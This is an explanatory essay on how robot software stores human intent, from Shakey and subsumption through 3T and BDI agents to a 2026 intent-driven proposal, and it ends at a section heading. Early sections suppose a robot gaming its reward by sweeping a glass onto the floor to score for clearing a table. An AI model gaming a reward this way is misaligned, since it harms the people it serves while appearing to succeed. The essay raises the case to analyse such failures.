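# How robots and other embodied AI systems represent human intent

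## What intent means in a robot and how robot software is layered

An embodied AI system is software that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a wheeled base, an arm on a workbench or a humanoid. People rarely want to control each joint, so they give the system a goal, in words or by showing what they want, and the software works out the movements. To do this, the software has to store what the person wants in some form, such as a logical formula, a line of text, a probability or a block of learned numbers. This stored form is the system's intent representation. Designs differ in where the representation sits in the software and in how much of the person's intent is preserved in the final motor commands.

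The instruction "tidy the table" leaves much of the speaker's intent unstated. Suppose the table holds two plates, a half-full glass, a passport and a ketchup bottle standing on its cap. The speaker has not said which of these should go, or where. Nor have they said whether a neat stack at one end counts as tidy or the table must be bare. They would be furious to find the passport in the bin, though they never thought to forbid it. Human intent covers the outcome a person wants and the conditions and limits they would insist on, stated or not.

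*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) lists intent among the things that shape a scene without appearing in its pixels. A better camera is therefore not enough for a robot to recognize intent. The paper gives the example of a ketchup bottle that someone stood upside down so that gravity would bring the sauce to the cap. A robot that set the bottle upright would make the table look tidier but undo what that person wanted.

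Some requests have no finished state. Firby's early-1990s paper *An Architecture for A Synthetic Vacuum Cleaner* sorts robot vacuum cleaners into three kinds. A "simple" one covers the floor in a spiral or a random walk and takes no instructions. A "synthetic" one maps the room, recognises what is in it and picks a suitable plan, such as stopping when a child comes in. Only an "intelligent" one can act on "Stay away from the baby". That request has to keep affecting the cleaning long after the person has spoken, so the software has to store it. Firby expected that only the intelligent machine would do in the home. He was wrong about the market, since fairly simple machines went on to sell by the million, although their owners clear the floor before using them.

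### Intent, task, reward and commitment

A robot's "intent" tends to refer to four different things. Human intent belongs to the person. A task specification is the part of that intent that someone has put into a form the machine accepts, such as the sentence "tidy the table" or a formula for an empty tabletop. The machine does not have whatever the writer left out. A reward signal is a number that a training procedure assigns to behaviour, so that the robot comes to do more of what scores well. If the robot gets one point for every object that leaves the table, carrying a glass to the sink scores the same as sweeping it onto the floor. A commitment is a goal or plan that the robot has adopted and keeps to until it achieves, revises or drops it. For example, a robot committed to taking the glass to the sink will go around a cat in its path and continue.

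A robot trained on that reward could commit to sweeping, persist at it and satisfy the formula, yet still leave broken glass on the owner's floor. So a robot's persistence in pursuing its goals is not evidence that it has the right ones.

Authors use "intent" and "intention" for both the person's wish and the robot's commitment. Zhu and colleagues mean the human purposes behind what a camera records. In *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, an account of a mobile robot from the Californian research institute SRI, the robot itself forms the "plans or intentions", and belief-desire-intention programs follow that usage. A robot described as one that "explicitly represents intentions" may therefore record its own plans but not what any person wants. It is clearer to use "intent" for the person and "commitment" for the robot.

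### Three levels of intention in people

Philosophers of action also have a layered account of intention. Raja Chatila, a Paris roboticist, summarised it in an article for Tech Briefs, drawing on a 2017 chapter he wrote with the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie and two others. A distal intention is the settled aim, such as clearing a table with someone. It guides and monitors what follows but leaves the timing open. A proximal intention ties the plan to the present situation, such as reaching for a particular bottle now because the partner wants to put it in the bin and it is too far away for him. A motor intention sets the fine detail of the grasp, on the shortest time scale.

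Chatila matches these to three levels of robot software. The decision level makes and supervises the plan, the execution level adapts each step to the circumstances, and the functional level contains the perception routines and motor loops. The comparison appeals to roboticists because both accounts address how an aim lasting minutes or hours can govern movements that need constant correction.

Chatila calls the parallel a convergence, which seems a little generous. He had co-designed a robot architecture with planning, control and functional levels some twenty years earlier, so one side of the comparison already existed, and the resemblance is not experimental evidence. A more serious limit is that all three levels describe the intention of whoever is acting. In a robot they therefore correspond to commitment, and a robot could have all three working correctly and still have misread the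 person's intent.

### Sense-plan-act

A layer is a part of the robot's software with its own job and speed. An interface is the agreed form in which one layer passes information to another, including refusals and failure reports. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* illustrates the difference in speeds with a student who may take a university course for the sake of a long career but has minutes at most to answer an exam question.

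The early designs had no such separation. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes sense-plan-act, the scheme that dominated AI until the mid-1980s. One component turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, a planner uses that model and a goal to compute a plan, and an executor runs the plan much as a computer runs a program. The executor gets a list of steps and a pointer to the current one, but not the goal, so if step three goes wrong, it may still run step four in a situation where that step makes no sense. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the researchers who chased the robot to hit its emergency stop.

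That description understates what Shakey, the best-known robot of the period, could do. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the reports on the machine, which SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972 and which could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. According to the Williams College course notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, Shakey's supervising program accepted a goal from the user and called a planner named STRIPS. It then kept comparing the state of the world with the conditions that each stretch of the plan required, and called STRIPS again if no stretch fitted any longer. The goal stayed available during execution, so the robot could make a new plan for it.

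Speed was the harder problem, because the whole cycle runs only as fast as its slowest part. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) describes a camera-guided cart that rolled a metre, stopped, took pictures, computed a new path and rolled again. A 20-metre course took about five hours. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, so a person crossing the room would have entered and left between two sets of photographs.

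### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the robot's control software by behaviour instead of by function. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it toward distant open space. All three run at once. A higher layer takes over through suppression, in which its message replaces the normal input of a lower-layer module for a set time. When the higher layer stops sending messages, the normal input gets through again. No module is in charge of the rest. Modules do not acknowledge messages, and Brooks notes that messages get lost quite often.

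He gives no cycle time for the layers, since each module reacts as messages arrive. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds, while the layer beneath it can stop the robot mid-movement.

The closest thing to a goal is in a module called Pathplan, which stores an angle to turn and a distance to travel, but not the reason for them. The robot's sonar supplies both numbers. When they pointed to a spot behind a wall, the robot usually stopped. Another module then detected that it was idle and started a new scan, which replaced the old target with a new one. This worked, but nothing recorded the failure, and there was nobody to report it to. Brooks wanted robots that do useful work without human "intervention, advice, or control", and his design has no way to receive instructions. About the only way to direct the robot was for two people to herd it through a doorway by walking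 towards it.

Brooks's early subsumption robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Later subsumption robots attempted more. Herbert, for example, searched an office for drink cans to retrieve, but Gat knows of no record of it completing a retrieval without a fault.

### The three-layer robot

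Tooth, a small 1989 robot with a different layered design, collected foam cups and carried them to a light dozens of times without failing. To make it collect anything else, someone had to rewrite its control program. In Gat's term, it was not "taskable". This property is the one that matters for human intent, since a machine that cannot take a new task has no use for a representation of what people want. At least three groups reached much the same solution at about the same time. Gat finds the earliest description of it in Firby's 1989 doctoral thesis.

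The bottom layer, the controller, runs feedback loops such as following a wall. The sequencer above it selects which loops run and with what settings. The top layer, a planner that Gat calls the deliberator, does slow work such as search. Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories of the past and the deliberator stores predictions of the future. In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) give cycle times for their version, 3T, of milliseconds at the bottom, tenths of a second in the middle and seconds to tens of seconds at the top.

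3T represents goals in both its planner and its sequencer. The planner holds the goals that a human supervisor has set and arranges them into a partly ordered list of tasks. For each task, the sequencer has a Reactive Action Package (RAP), a routine with a "succeed" clause that specifies the condition that must hold at the end. For example, the succeed clause in a RAP for attaching a robot to a spacecraft is that the robot has docked. The RAP has two methods, a magnet for hulls that contain iron and a gripper for those that do not. As Firby explains, the sequencer checks whether a method has achieved its goal and, if not, tries another until one works or none is left. Because the code specifies the goal separately from the methods, the robot can change methods while pursuing the same goal.

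Failures in lower layers can also change the plans made in higher ones. Bonasso and colleagues let users break parts of a simulated space-station robot in the middle of a task. When an arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other one, and the planner reassigned the arms in later tasks. Worse damage made the planner drop a work site, and enough damage made it cancel the whole plan and send the robot back to its dock.

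Very little else passes between the layers. The sequencer sends orders to switch skills on or off, and the skills return short signals that an event has occurred. This makes the layers easy to replace, and the planner and the RAPs moved from simulation to real arms essentially unchanged. But the reasons for an order reach the sequencer and not the skills. An instruction like "Mind the passport" affects the motors only if someone has turned it into a setting for a skill or an event for a skill to detect.

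Builders disagreed about which layer should direct the others. In 3T the planner hands tasks down, while in Gat's own ATLANTIS the sequencer calls the planner as needed. A goal can also be represented in the middle layer alone. Firby's robot Chip picked up hundreds of pieces of litter from the floor with no planner running. Gat says the choice of three layers comes from experience with the algorithms that worked, and that the planner could be part of the controller if it were fast enough or the environment changed slowly enough. A 2026 proposal for intent-driven embodied AI has four layers.

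### Terms for the parts

Gat conceded that the three-layer design largely ignored sensor processing, learning and world modelling. Several terms that roboticists now use concern these areas.

- Grounding ties a word or symbol to a particular object, place or action in the robot's surroundings. For "the mug" that means this mug, at this position on the table, and not the one on the shelf.
- An affordance is an action that an object or situation makes possible for a given body. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to grasp a mug, with the hand around its body or hooked through its handle. A robot whose gripper is too narrow for the body is left with the handle.
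- A skill is a ready-made behaviour that a higher layer can call. To grasp a handle, Bonasso and colleagues combine tracking the handle by camera, moving the hand towards it and closing the gripper on contact. The combination is useful only if the robot is already in front of a handle.
- A policy maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Gat's robot Alfred had a hand-written one for steering: with an obstacle ahead on the left and none on the right, turn slowly to the right. A trained network can do the same job with learned numbers in place of the rule.
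- A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, usually in response to a candidate action. If the arm pushes the tray to the left, the glass behind it will fall. Older authors, Gat among them, use the phrase for a description of the surroundings as they are now.
- A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. From a picture of the table and "put the bottle in the bin", it computes the next small motions of the arm and gripper. It need not contain anything like a succeed clause.

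### Four questions for any robot

Robots this different are hard to compare part by part. Four questions apply to all of them.

1. Where does the system hold the person's intent? The answer may be a formula, a sentence or the weights of a network, and for some robots it is "nowhere".
2. In what form does the intent cross from one layer to the next? A sentence can carry a reason along with an order. A skill name with two settings cannot.
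3. Who can revise or refuse it? People change their minds, and a lower layer may find an order impossible or dangerous. Alfred had a routine, always running, that slowed or stopped the robot near obstacles whatever the sequencer had selected. A component of this kind, close to the motors, is a safety filter, and it can block an action without any record of what the action was for.
4. How did anyone test this? At a 1993 contest Alfred was the only robot to complete a coffee delivery, although someone had to tell it when the pot was near because it had no sensor that could detect one. That result, like Chip's litter count and Brooks's hours without a collision, measures performance on a job that engineers had already defined. To find out whether a robot has grasped what a person wants, the experimenter has to leave something out of the instruction.

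## Intent-driven embodied AI, a four-layer proposal of 2026

The three-layer robots of the 1990s stored goals in the planner or the sequencer but never passed the reasons for those goals to the skills. Nanning Zheng, who directs the AI and robotics institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, thinks a robot should store the reasons too. In *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, his August 2026 review article in *National Science Review*, he asks designers to make intent a separate variable that the software would state explicitly, revise when circumstances change and use to check the robot's behaviour.

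Zheng distinguishes an intent from a task and a goal. A task specifies what to do, and a goal specifies the outcome. An intent also covers why that outcome is appropriate, under what constraints the robot should pursue it, and how to revise it when the evidence or the person's preferences change. He defines an intent as "an explicit and revisable cognitive commitment" that links a desired future state with assumptions about the context, expectations about cause and effect, limits on execution and value boundaries.

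For Zheng, an intent is therefore a robot's commitment combined with an account of the human's intent, and that account can be wrong. Treating intent as commitment is an old idea. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition of intent as "choice with commitment", and belief-desire-intention programs have long worked along the same lines.

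### What Zheng thinks is wrong with current robots

Zheng calls most current systems "correlation-driven", meaning that they turn inputs into outputs using statistical patterns in past data. They receive a person's intent as a prompt, a reward for one task or an objective implicit in their training. He expects a robot's small errors to add up over a chain of tasks until the steps no longer serve one purpose. He also warns that a robot optimising for an end state may choose whatever scores best even if it is unsafe, such as sweeping a glass onto the floor. In agents that run on language models or VLAs, he says, intent held in a prompt or a reward "may drift" during a long task.

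Zheng made a related complaint in a July 2026 lecture. He blamed language models' false statements on their reliance on statistical association and their weak causal reasoning, as Yu Yan reported in *Academician Zheng Nanning on Embodied Intelligence* (2026). In a system that acts in a complex environment, such an error can become a wrong action.

Zheng gives no figures on how often intent drifts and cites no source for his sentence on drift. For the broader claim that current systems struggle to stay coherent over long tasks, he cites a 2022 paper in which Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward number is not enough. Their argument about rewards does not document robots losing track of what they were doing.

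Calling a prompt implicit is also a little unfair, since anyone can read and edit "make a banana milkshake", unlike the weights of a network. But the sentence has no link to the specific banana on the counter, no condition for counting the job as done, and no place to record that a lower layer rejected a command. Zheng's complaint makes more sense if it is about these missing parts.

His own design from a year earlier also lacked them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, built their framework from a world model, representation learning, causal reasoning and generative AI, which served as the interface to human intent. A person gave a large model a request in words or pictures, the model interpreted it and produced a decision, and the robot acted on that decision. The 2026 review criticises roughly this arrangement.

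### Grounding and concepts

Zheng divides the software into four layers by content: what things are, how they behave, what the robot has committed to, and what it may do. In 3T, by contrast, each layer has its own speed, and Zheng gives no cycle times. He describes the layers as constraining one another, rather than as a simple stack in which each calls the one below. The control policies that move the robot are outside the four layers.

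*Semantic grounding* uses raw data from cameras, touch sensors and language to identify objects and their attributes, relations and affordances. Zheng's running example is the request "prepare a banana milkshake". The grounding layer has to find the banana, milk, containers and tools in this kitchen, work out what the robot can do with each, and update the results as things move.

He suggests four techniques for this. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching pictures and words similar codes and mismatched ones different codes. Causal models describe how actions affect objects. A digital twin, a virtual copy of the kitchen, lets the software try a risky action where nothing can break. Interactive exploration means acting to find something out, such as lifting a carton to learn whether it contains milk.

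*Concept generation and learning* turns these descriptions into a world model. Zheng's version is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges record their spatial, temporal and causal dependencies. The graph should describe what exists, predict what may happen and show which actions are feasible. A robot starts with rough concepts and refines them by watching what its actions do. The concept "banana" has to include colour and shape, but also that a ripe banana deforms and a sliced one is slippery. A plan that ignored these physical properties might call for a firm grip and crush the banana too early.

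The robot's current intent affects both layers by determining which features of the scene the grounding layer picks out and which concepts are worth learning. This saves effort, since any kitchen contains far more facts than the recipe needs. The risk is that a robot that has misread the request will gather evidence relevant to the misreading. Zheng addresses the related problem of strong prior assumptions by letting sensor evidence override them. This does not correct a misread request, because sensors that can detect an empty carton cannot detect that the speaker wanted something else.

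### The intent layer

*Intent modeling* sits between the world model and the control policies. It takes an underspecified goal, the grounded objects and the learned concepts, and produces structured objectives that guide perception, learning and action. Zheng wants the robot to be able to evaluate, revise or abandon these objectives before acting on them.

The layer stores intents as a hierarchy. The top level holds slow-changing objectives that come from values, the middle level holds the goals of particular tasks, and the bottom level holds sub-intents and target states. Zheng argues for this layer but does not apply the milkshake example to it. If he did, the top level might hold "look after the people in this house", the middle level "a banana milkshake for one", and the bottom level "slice the banana", with slices on the board as the target state. If the knife is missing, the robot can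 replace the slicing step without changing the two levels above it.

The intent layer also ranks what is in view. Zheng calls the ranking an importance field: the system learns to score every object or region by how much its properties bear on the current goal. He groups the properties into three sorts:

- physical, such as shape, location and material
- motion-related, such as velocity, trajectory and stability
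- behavioural, such as an object's role in the plan, its risk and its relevance to the task

The scores determine where the robot looks and how it allocates computation. A dull glass near the edge of the counter may score higher than a bright fridge magnet that stands out in the camera image. The method works less well for things that people care about but do not mention. A passport on a table contributes nothing to the task of tidying the table, so it will score high only if the software already lists it as risky to lose.

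When resources are short, the robot uses confidence estimates and priorities to decide which intents to pursue, suspend or abandon. Time windows control how long it maintains an intent. "Undo–replace" strategies let it replace part of the hierarchy when the surroundings change or a value conflict comes up. When several robots or people work together, they negotiate shared intents.

Zheng does not specify whether the confidence estimate measures the chance that the robot has understood the person or the chance that it can do the job. A single number would mix the two up, although they call for different responses. A robot that is unsure whether Ana wants a milkshake should ask her, but one that knows she does and doubts that it can open the milk should try another grip or fetch help.

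Undoing also has a physical limit. The software can delete "slice the banana" from its hierarchy at any time, but this does not restore a banana that has already been sliced. Revision is therefore most useful before an irreversible step, and the review includes no rule for recognising such steps.

Few of the review's 181 references support this layer. Zheng cites one paper for the hierarchy, from 2016, on inferring people's intent from video, and a network that recognises places for attention guided by the importance field. He cites nothing when he introduces confidence estimates, time windows and undo–replace, so an engineer who wanted to build them would have to work out the details alone.

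### Limits on one intent and limits on all of them

*Value alignment* determines which candidate intents, plans and actions the robot may carry out. Zheng proposes a module that turns laws, organisational policies and human norms into constraints, reward terms and weights that a machine can use. A set of named concepts, such as "unsafe distance", would let people monitor the robot's judgements and examine them afterwards. In the milkshake example, the robot has to balance the user's preferences, safety in preparing and carrying the drink, health, efficiency and cost.

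Zheng draws on existing methods here too. In a constrained Markov decision process, the planner maximises expected reward while keeping a separate expected cost, such as time spent too close to a person, under a fixed bound. Corrigibility mechanisms keep the robot responsive when people intervene. Zheng also names inverse reward design as a way of learning values from preferences and feedback, but that method treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. The paper he cites for it, by Hejna and Sadigh, is about inverse preference learning, a different method that trains a policy from people's choices without a reward function.

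An intent can include limits specific to its task, such as a deadline, a resource budget, conditions for execution or a safety margin. The value layer holds limits that apply across tasks, including safety, legality, ethical principles, human preferences and cultural norms. For a milkshake, "use no more than one banana" is part of the intent, while "do not serve people food that will make them ill" is in the value layer because it applies to every meal. An intent may contain a local version of a value, such as a lower blender speed near a child, but the value layer still evaluates it.

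When the two conflict, the value layer has priority. It can reject, revise or suspend an intent, or require a person to confirm it. Unlike Alfred's collision routine, the value layer acts on the stated purpose before anything moves. Zheng keeps low-level safety filters, such as control barrier functions, as a separate protection during movement.

The proposal represents human intent in two layers. The intent layer contains the request, while the value layer contains much of what the person assumes without saying.

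### A conflict over milk

The following case is an illustration and does not come from the review. Ana asks her kitchen robot to make a banana milkshake for her nephew Leo, who leaves in ten minutes. The robot's stored intent might contain:

- **Desired state:** Leo has a glass of banana milkshake.
- **Reason:** he should have something in his stomach before the journey.
- **Assumptions:** the milk is fresh, and Leo can drink milk.
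- **Limits:** ten minutes, one banana, blender lid on.

The robot goes to the fridge for the milk and finds a note on the door that reads "Leo: no dairy". It still has time, a banana and a lid, so the intent's own limits are met. But one of the intent's assumptions now looks false, and the value layer, which contains the rule about food that makes people ill, suspends the intent.

The value layer could now reject the intent, and Leo would travel hungry. It could instead revise the intent by replacing "pour milk" with "pour oat drink", which keeps the reason and the deadline, or it could require Ana's confirmation. Asking her is probably best, because the note may be years old and she may know that Leo can't stand oat drink. If she confirms the change, the robot continues with a new sub-intent and the same goal. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, the deadline passes and the robot drops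 the intent.

A robot with only a prompt might also read the note and stop, if its language model were good enough. The stored intent helps because "Leo can drink milk" was already on record, so a fairly simple check could catch the contradiction. But the software had to choose to list that assumption out of the hundreds that a milkshake depends on, and Zheng does not explain how it would do so. If a language model writes the list, the robot's grasp of what Ana left unsaid depends on how good that model is.

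Now suppose that Ana reads the note and replies, "Give him the milk anyway." Zheng puts both human preferences and safety in the value layer, so giving that layer priority over intent does not settle the conflict between them. He also makes people the final judges of value. The outcome may depend on how the engineers encoded the rule. Zheng describes values as competing quantities that the robot can trade off, and if the rule works that way, enough urgency could outweigh a dairy allergy. For cars, he wants hard constraints on which trajectories are admissible, and a hard constraint here would rule out the milk. He offers no general test for which values should be hard constraints.

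### Seven interface mechanisms

Zheng groups the technology that would connect these layers into seven "pillars", each placed at a point between request and movement where robots often go wrong.

| Mechanism | Receives | Returns | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent capture and semantic modeling | Instructions, observations of the scene, state of the robot's body | Grounded objects, relations, constraints and candidate subgoals | A vague request with no tie to the scene or the robot's abilities |
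| Human priors and intuitive reasoning | Grounded task variables and uncertainty estimates | Assumptions, "what if" predictions and conditions for overriding them | Poor behaviour when data are scarce or the setting is unfamiliar |
| World models and contextualized planning | Subgoals, candidate trajectories and scene predictions | Repair signals when a prediction conflicts with feasibility, safety or values | Plans that sound right but cannot work, and movements that stray from the intent |
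| Bidirectional alignment and explainable interaction | Candidate intents, predicted outcomes and explanations, for people to inspect | Preferences, corrections and requests for clarification | Silent commitment to an uncertain reading |
| Conflict detection and multi-agent coordination | Each agent's intents, role, resource claims and proposed trajectory | Conflict labels, priorities for negotiation, revised roles or trajectories | Incompatible goals, confused roles and collisions |
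| Safety boundaries and verifiability | Proposed control actions | Safe controls, with rejected actions sent back to planning | Dangerous movement, including after a sensor or motor failure |
| Online learning and knowledge evolution | Execution records, human corrections and new tasks | Updated skills, concepts or specialist modules | Loss of old skills and failure to adapt to new conditions |

Several of these mechanisms send failures and corrections back up the layers as well as orders down. For example, Zheng's safety mechanism returns any action it blocks so the planner can revise it. The planner would also need the reason for the block to make a useful revision, but Zheng does not list that reason among the mechanism's outputs.

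Much of the technology already exists in separate systems. SayCan, for example, screens a language model's suggestions against what a robot can do. Existing techniques differ in how much a person can check. Some world models, such as Dreamer, predict the future in compact hidden codes, which Zheng values for their efficiency. Others, such as TesserAct, predict how a three-dimensional scene will change, and a person or program can inspect that scene before the robot moves. Designers who want a robot's intent to be checkable have a reason to prefer predicted scenes, at least for risky steps.

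Zheng says the framework is compatible with older ways of representing goals, including belief-desire-intention agents and hierarchical reinforcement learning, and does not replace them. It would treat their outputs as candidate commitments and keep each one linked to the scene, the user's situation and the value constraints while the robot acts on it. Compared with the Reactive Action Packages of 3T, Zheng's intents add the reason for the goal, the assumptions behind it and a higher layer with the authority to stop it.

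### No experiment and no data format

The review reports no experiment of its own. Zheng cites many robots and algorithms that do part of what the four layers are meant to do, but he does not describe one system that combines all four, so the benefit of combining them is a hypothesis. A fair test would compare two robots with the same sensors, skills and language model, only one of which has an intent layer. Experimenters could leave a limit out of the instructions, change the request halfway through a long task, and count how often each robot did what the person wanted. Zheng suggests a related test for prior assumptions, using cases in which the robot must give up an initially plausible assumption to behave correctly.

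Zheng does not specify a data format either. His definition lists what an intent should link together, but "Leo can drink milk" could be a sentence, a logical formula or a probability, and each allows a different kind of check. A program can test a formula if someone has defined its terms, but checking a sentence requires a language model, which brings back the opaque judgement that an explicit intent was meant to remove. Without a format, two laboratories could build incompatible systems and both call them intent-driven. He hopes for future "machine-checkable intent contracts" that cover subgoals, roles, budgets and safety limits. In *Embodied Intelligence, Growing in the Physical World* (2026), an article for the *People's Daily*, he acknowledges that standards and interface specifications for the whole field are still developing.

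The word "verifiable" also overstates what current methods can do. Zheng notes that strong safety guarantees usually apply only to restricted models and bounded periods. One of his examples of a provable property is a minimum distance to obstacles. Such a proof could show that the robot will not hit Leo with the glass, but not that Ana wanted a milkshake. Checking the robot's behaviour against the stored intent can't show this either, because the stored intent is the robot's own account of the request.

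Zheng's public examples apply the idea even more loosely. After the July lecture, a manufacturer asked him where intent-driven models would be most valuable in a factory. According to Yu, Zheng suggested analysing process parameters for possible improvements, supervising production against the product's final specifications, and reproducing the state of the line in a digital twin. These uses may well be valuable, but a target specification is close to the plain task goal that the review distinguishes from an intent.

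Other researchers do not yet seem to have published a response to the review, which is only two months old.

### Four limits that Zheng admits

Zheng makes intent a "first-class system component", which he concedes requires more memory and computation. Keeping a hierarchy of commitments, limits and revisions may not be worthwhile for simple control problems or when the robot must react in real time. According to the *People's Daily* article, large models are already hard to run in real time on a robot's own hardware.

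An explicit level for intent need not increase computation, however. *EviSeek* (2026) describes an agent that explores its surroundings to answer questions. The agent chooses an "intent", such as what to look into next, and the software turns it into several actions. On 3,436 questions, it answered 53.08% correctly and used 5,591 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, per step. When it had to choose one elementary action at a time, accuracy fell to 50.84% and token use rose to 12,863 per step. A single model without the surrounding framework answered 46.71% correctly and used 6,127 tokens per step, but took far fewer steps. Multiplying average tokens per step by average steps gives roughly 98,000 tokens per question for the full system, 171,000 without intents and 57,000 for the single model. Because these intents are the agent's own next moves rather than a person's wishes,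 the result concerns how much computation an explicit middle level requires, not whether a robot understands people better.

Zheng also claims that explicit intent makes robots more robust, but he admits that linking the layers lets an error in one affect the others. If the grounding layer misses the note on the fridge, the value layer has no basis for ruling out the milk. The robot might also refuse Leo a milkshake because the grounding layer misread a note about Leon. The links may make such errors easier to trace, since an engineer can see which layer first had the wrong fact. But this helps only after a failure, and only if the stored records reflect what actually drove the robot's behaviour.

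If intents are revisable, a robot must revise them often enough to take account of new information, but not so often that it keeps changing course. Zheng calls this trade-off an open problem, particularly for long tasks and groups of robots. The gap is serious because the value of a commitment depends on when the robot should break it. 3T's narrower but workable answer was to replan when a part broke. Zheng's robot would also have to respond to changes in what people want, which people seldom signal clearly.

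Finally, Zheng accepts that an implicit objective or ordinary feedback control may work better for short, well-defined tasks and low-level motor control. The review's conclusion therefore limits the case for explicit intent to robots that work on open-ended or long tasks, among people, or where safety is critical. A household robot does both kinds of work in the same afternoon, and Zheng gives no rule for when it should use explicit intent.

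Even within that scope, the intent layer matters more in some of his applications than in others. He emphasizes concept learning most for household robots and perception most for self-driving cars. The intent layer's role is clearest for drones sharing an air corridor and robots building a base on the Moon. Lunar robots may lose contact with one another and with their supervisors, so each needs a record of what the others have committed to do.

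A robot test from Seoul fits the idea that an explicit outcome helps mainly when the instruction contains something to remember. In *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, Ralls reports on Dynin-Robotics, a model that predicts what the finished scene should look like and uses that picture to guide a robot arm. It completed 78.4% of attempts across four tasks, against 76.9% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Its lead came from stacking cubes in a colour order given in the instruction. It succeeded at this 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for π0.5 and 42.0% for NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy. Cosmos Policy did best at the other three tasks, which were moving fruit, sorting cubes and stacking cubes in any order.

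In simulation, predicting the goal picture improved performance only when the model also predicted the next scene. Predicting either one alone gave worse results than predicting neither.

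## A robot that reasons about its own commitments

Zheng leaves open how often a robot should reconsider its commitments, a question that philosophers and programmers had already taken up in the 1980s. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. While an agent weighs its options, the world can change and make its assumptions wrong. An agent that constantly reconsidered every decision would decide late, and often on outdated information.

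Their remedy is a commitment, which they call an "intention". Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops comparing it with everything else she might do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go. The plan can leave details open, as when a person decides to buy a book and chooses between Visa and MasterCard later.

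A robot also has to reconsider its plans sometimes. In the 1988 design, a filter discards new options that conflict with an existing plan, and an override reopens the plan if an option meets conditions the designer has set. The paper's example is Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out with a new picture tube for a faulty computer display. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile because turning it up costs almost nothing. If the robot finds that it could repair the old tube, a slightly better choice may not justify the time spent weighing repair against replacement.

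Bratman and colleagues call a robot cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it carries on. They argue that no design can make the right choice every time, since the robot would in effect need to know the result of deliberating before deciding whether to deliberate. Making the robot less cautious also makes it miss more good opportunities.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

The 1988 paper was a specification, and it left much of the machinery for others to build. The programs that followed became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs are the software's records of the world, desires are outcomes it could pursue, and intentions are the goals and plans it has adopted. A typical program repeats this cycle:

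1. Update the beliefs from new sensor readings and messages.
2. List the options that are now open, and choose a goal.
3. Commit to a plan for that goal, usually from a library that a programmer has written.
4. Carry out the next step.
5. Drop commitments that have succeeded or become impossible, reconsider others if necessary, and start again.

The separate store of intentions distinguishes this design from one that simply picks the best action each time. Two robots with the same beliefs and desires can act differently if one of them has already committed to something. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) therefore gives intention equal status with belief and desire in its logic. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), the strength of a commitment depends on the conditions under which the agent may drop its goal. Designers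 still use the scheme. *CEAA* (Hadjiliasi and Nisiotis, 2026) builds it into an architecture for virtual characters in game engines.

Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2020), in *What do you really want to do?*, object that BDI agents do not learn from experience and make it hard to represent goals explicitly or reason about them. Their robots use a logical theory of commitment developed largely at Texas Tech University.

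### How a commitment looks in logic

*A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents* (Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini, 2015) presents its theory as a precise, executable version of BDI. The theory consists of 40 axioms that describe how an agent's commitments change. A program translates them into an extension of Answer Set Prolog, a logic-programming language that lets software withdraw earlier conclusions when it receives new facts.

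The basic unit is an activity, which has a name, a goal and a plan for reaching it. In the running example of *An Architecture for Intentional Agents* (Blount, 2013), an agent called Bob is in room 1 and has to meet John, who is in room 3. Bob's activity has the goal "Bob and John are in the same room" and a plan with two steps, moving to room 2 and then to room 3.

Two changeable facts make up most of Bob's mental state. One records that a goal is active. The other, status(M, K), records how far activity M has got: K is −1 if the activity is not running, 0 once Bob has started it, and then the number of the last step he completed. Mental actions change these facts in the same way that physical actions change Bob's location:

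- start(M) causes status(M, 0)
- stop(M) causes status(M, −1)
- select(G) causes active_goal(G)
- abandon(G) causes ¬active_goal(G), where ¬ means "not"

Bob starts and stops activities himself, but his boss decides which goals to select and abandon. A physical action can change Bob's status as well as his location. When he walks into room 2, for example, his status goes from 0 to 1.

Persistence means that an agent normally keeps an unfulfilled commitment. The theory needs little beyond inertia to express this, inertia being the rule that a fact stays true until something changes it. An active goal therefore remains active until it comes true or the boss abandons it. Non-procrastination means that the agent carries out an intended action as soon as it can. Slides by the Texas Tech University Knowledge Representation Group illustrate both principles with a program. Given only that an agent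 intends an action at step 1, the program concludes that the action occurs at step 1. If someone adds that it did not occur then, the program concludes that it occurs at step 2.

At each step, the agent checks its current activity. If the activity may still lead to the goal, the agent carries out the next action. If the goal is no longer active, or the agent no longer expects the activity to achieve it, the agent stops the activity. If a goal is active but has no activity, the agent chooses one and starts it. Otherwise, it waits.

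These rules favour boldness in Bratman's trade-off. If a short cut to room 3 opened while Bob was walking, the rules would not make him take it, because his old plan would still work. Bob is also optimistic when he hears that John has left room 3. He reasons that John has gone to room 2 or room 4, and continues to room 2 because his plan works under one of those explanations. He changes the plan only when he finds the room empty.

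### From Bob to a robot

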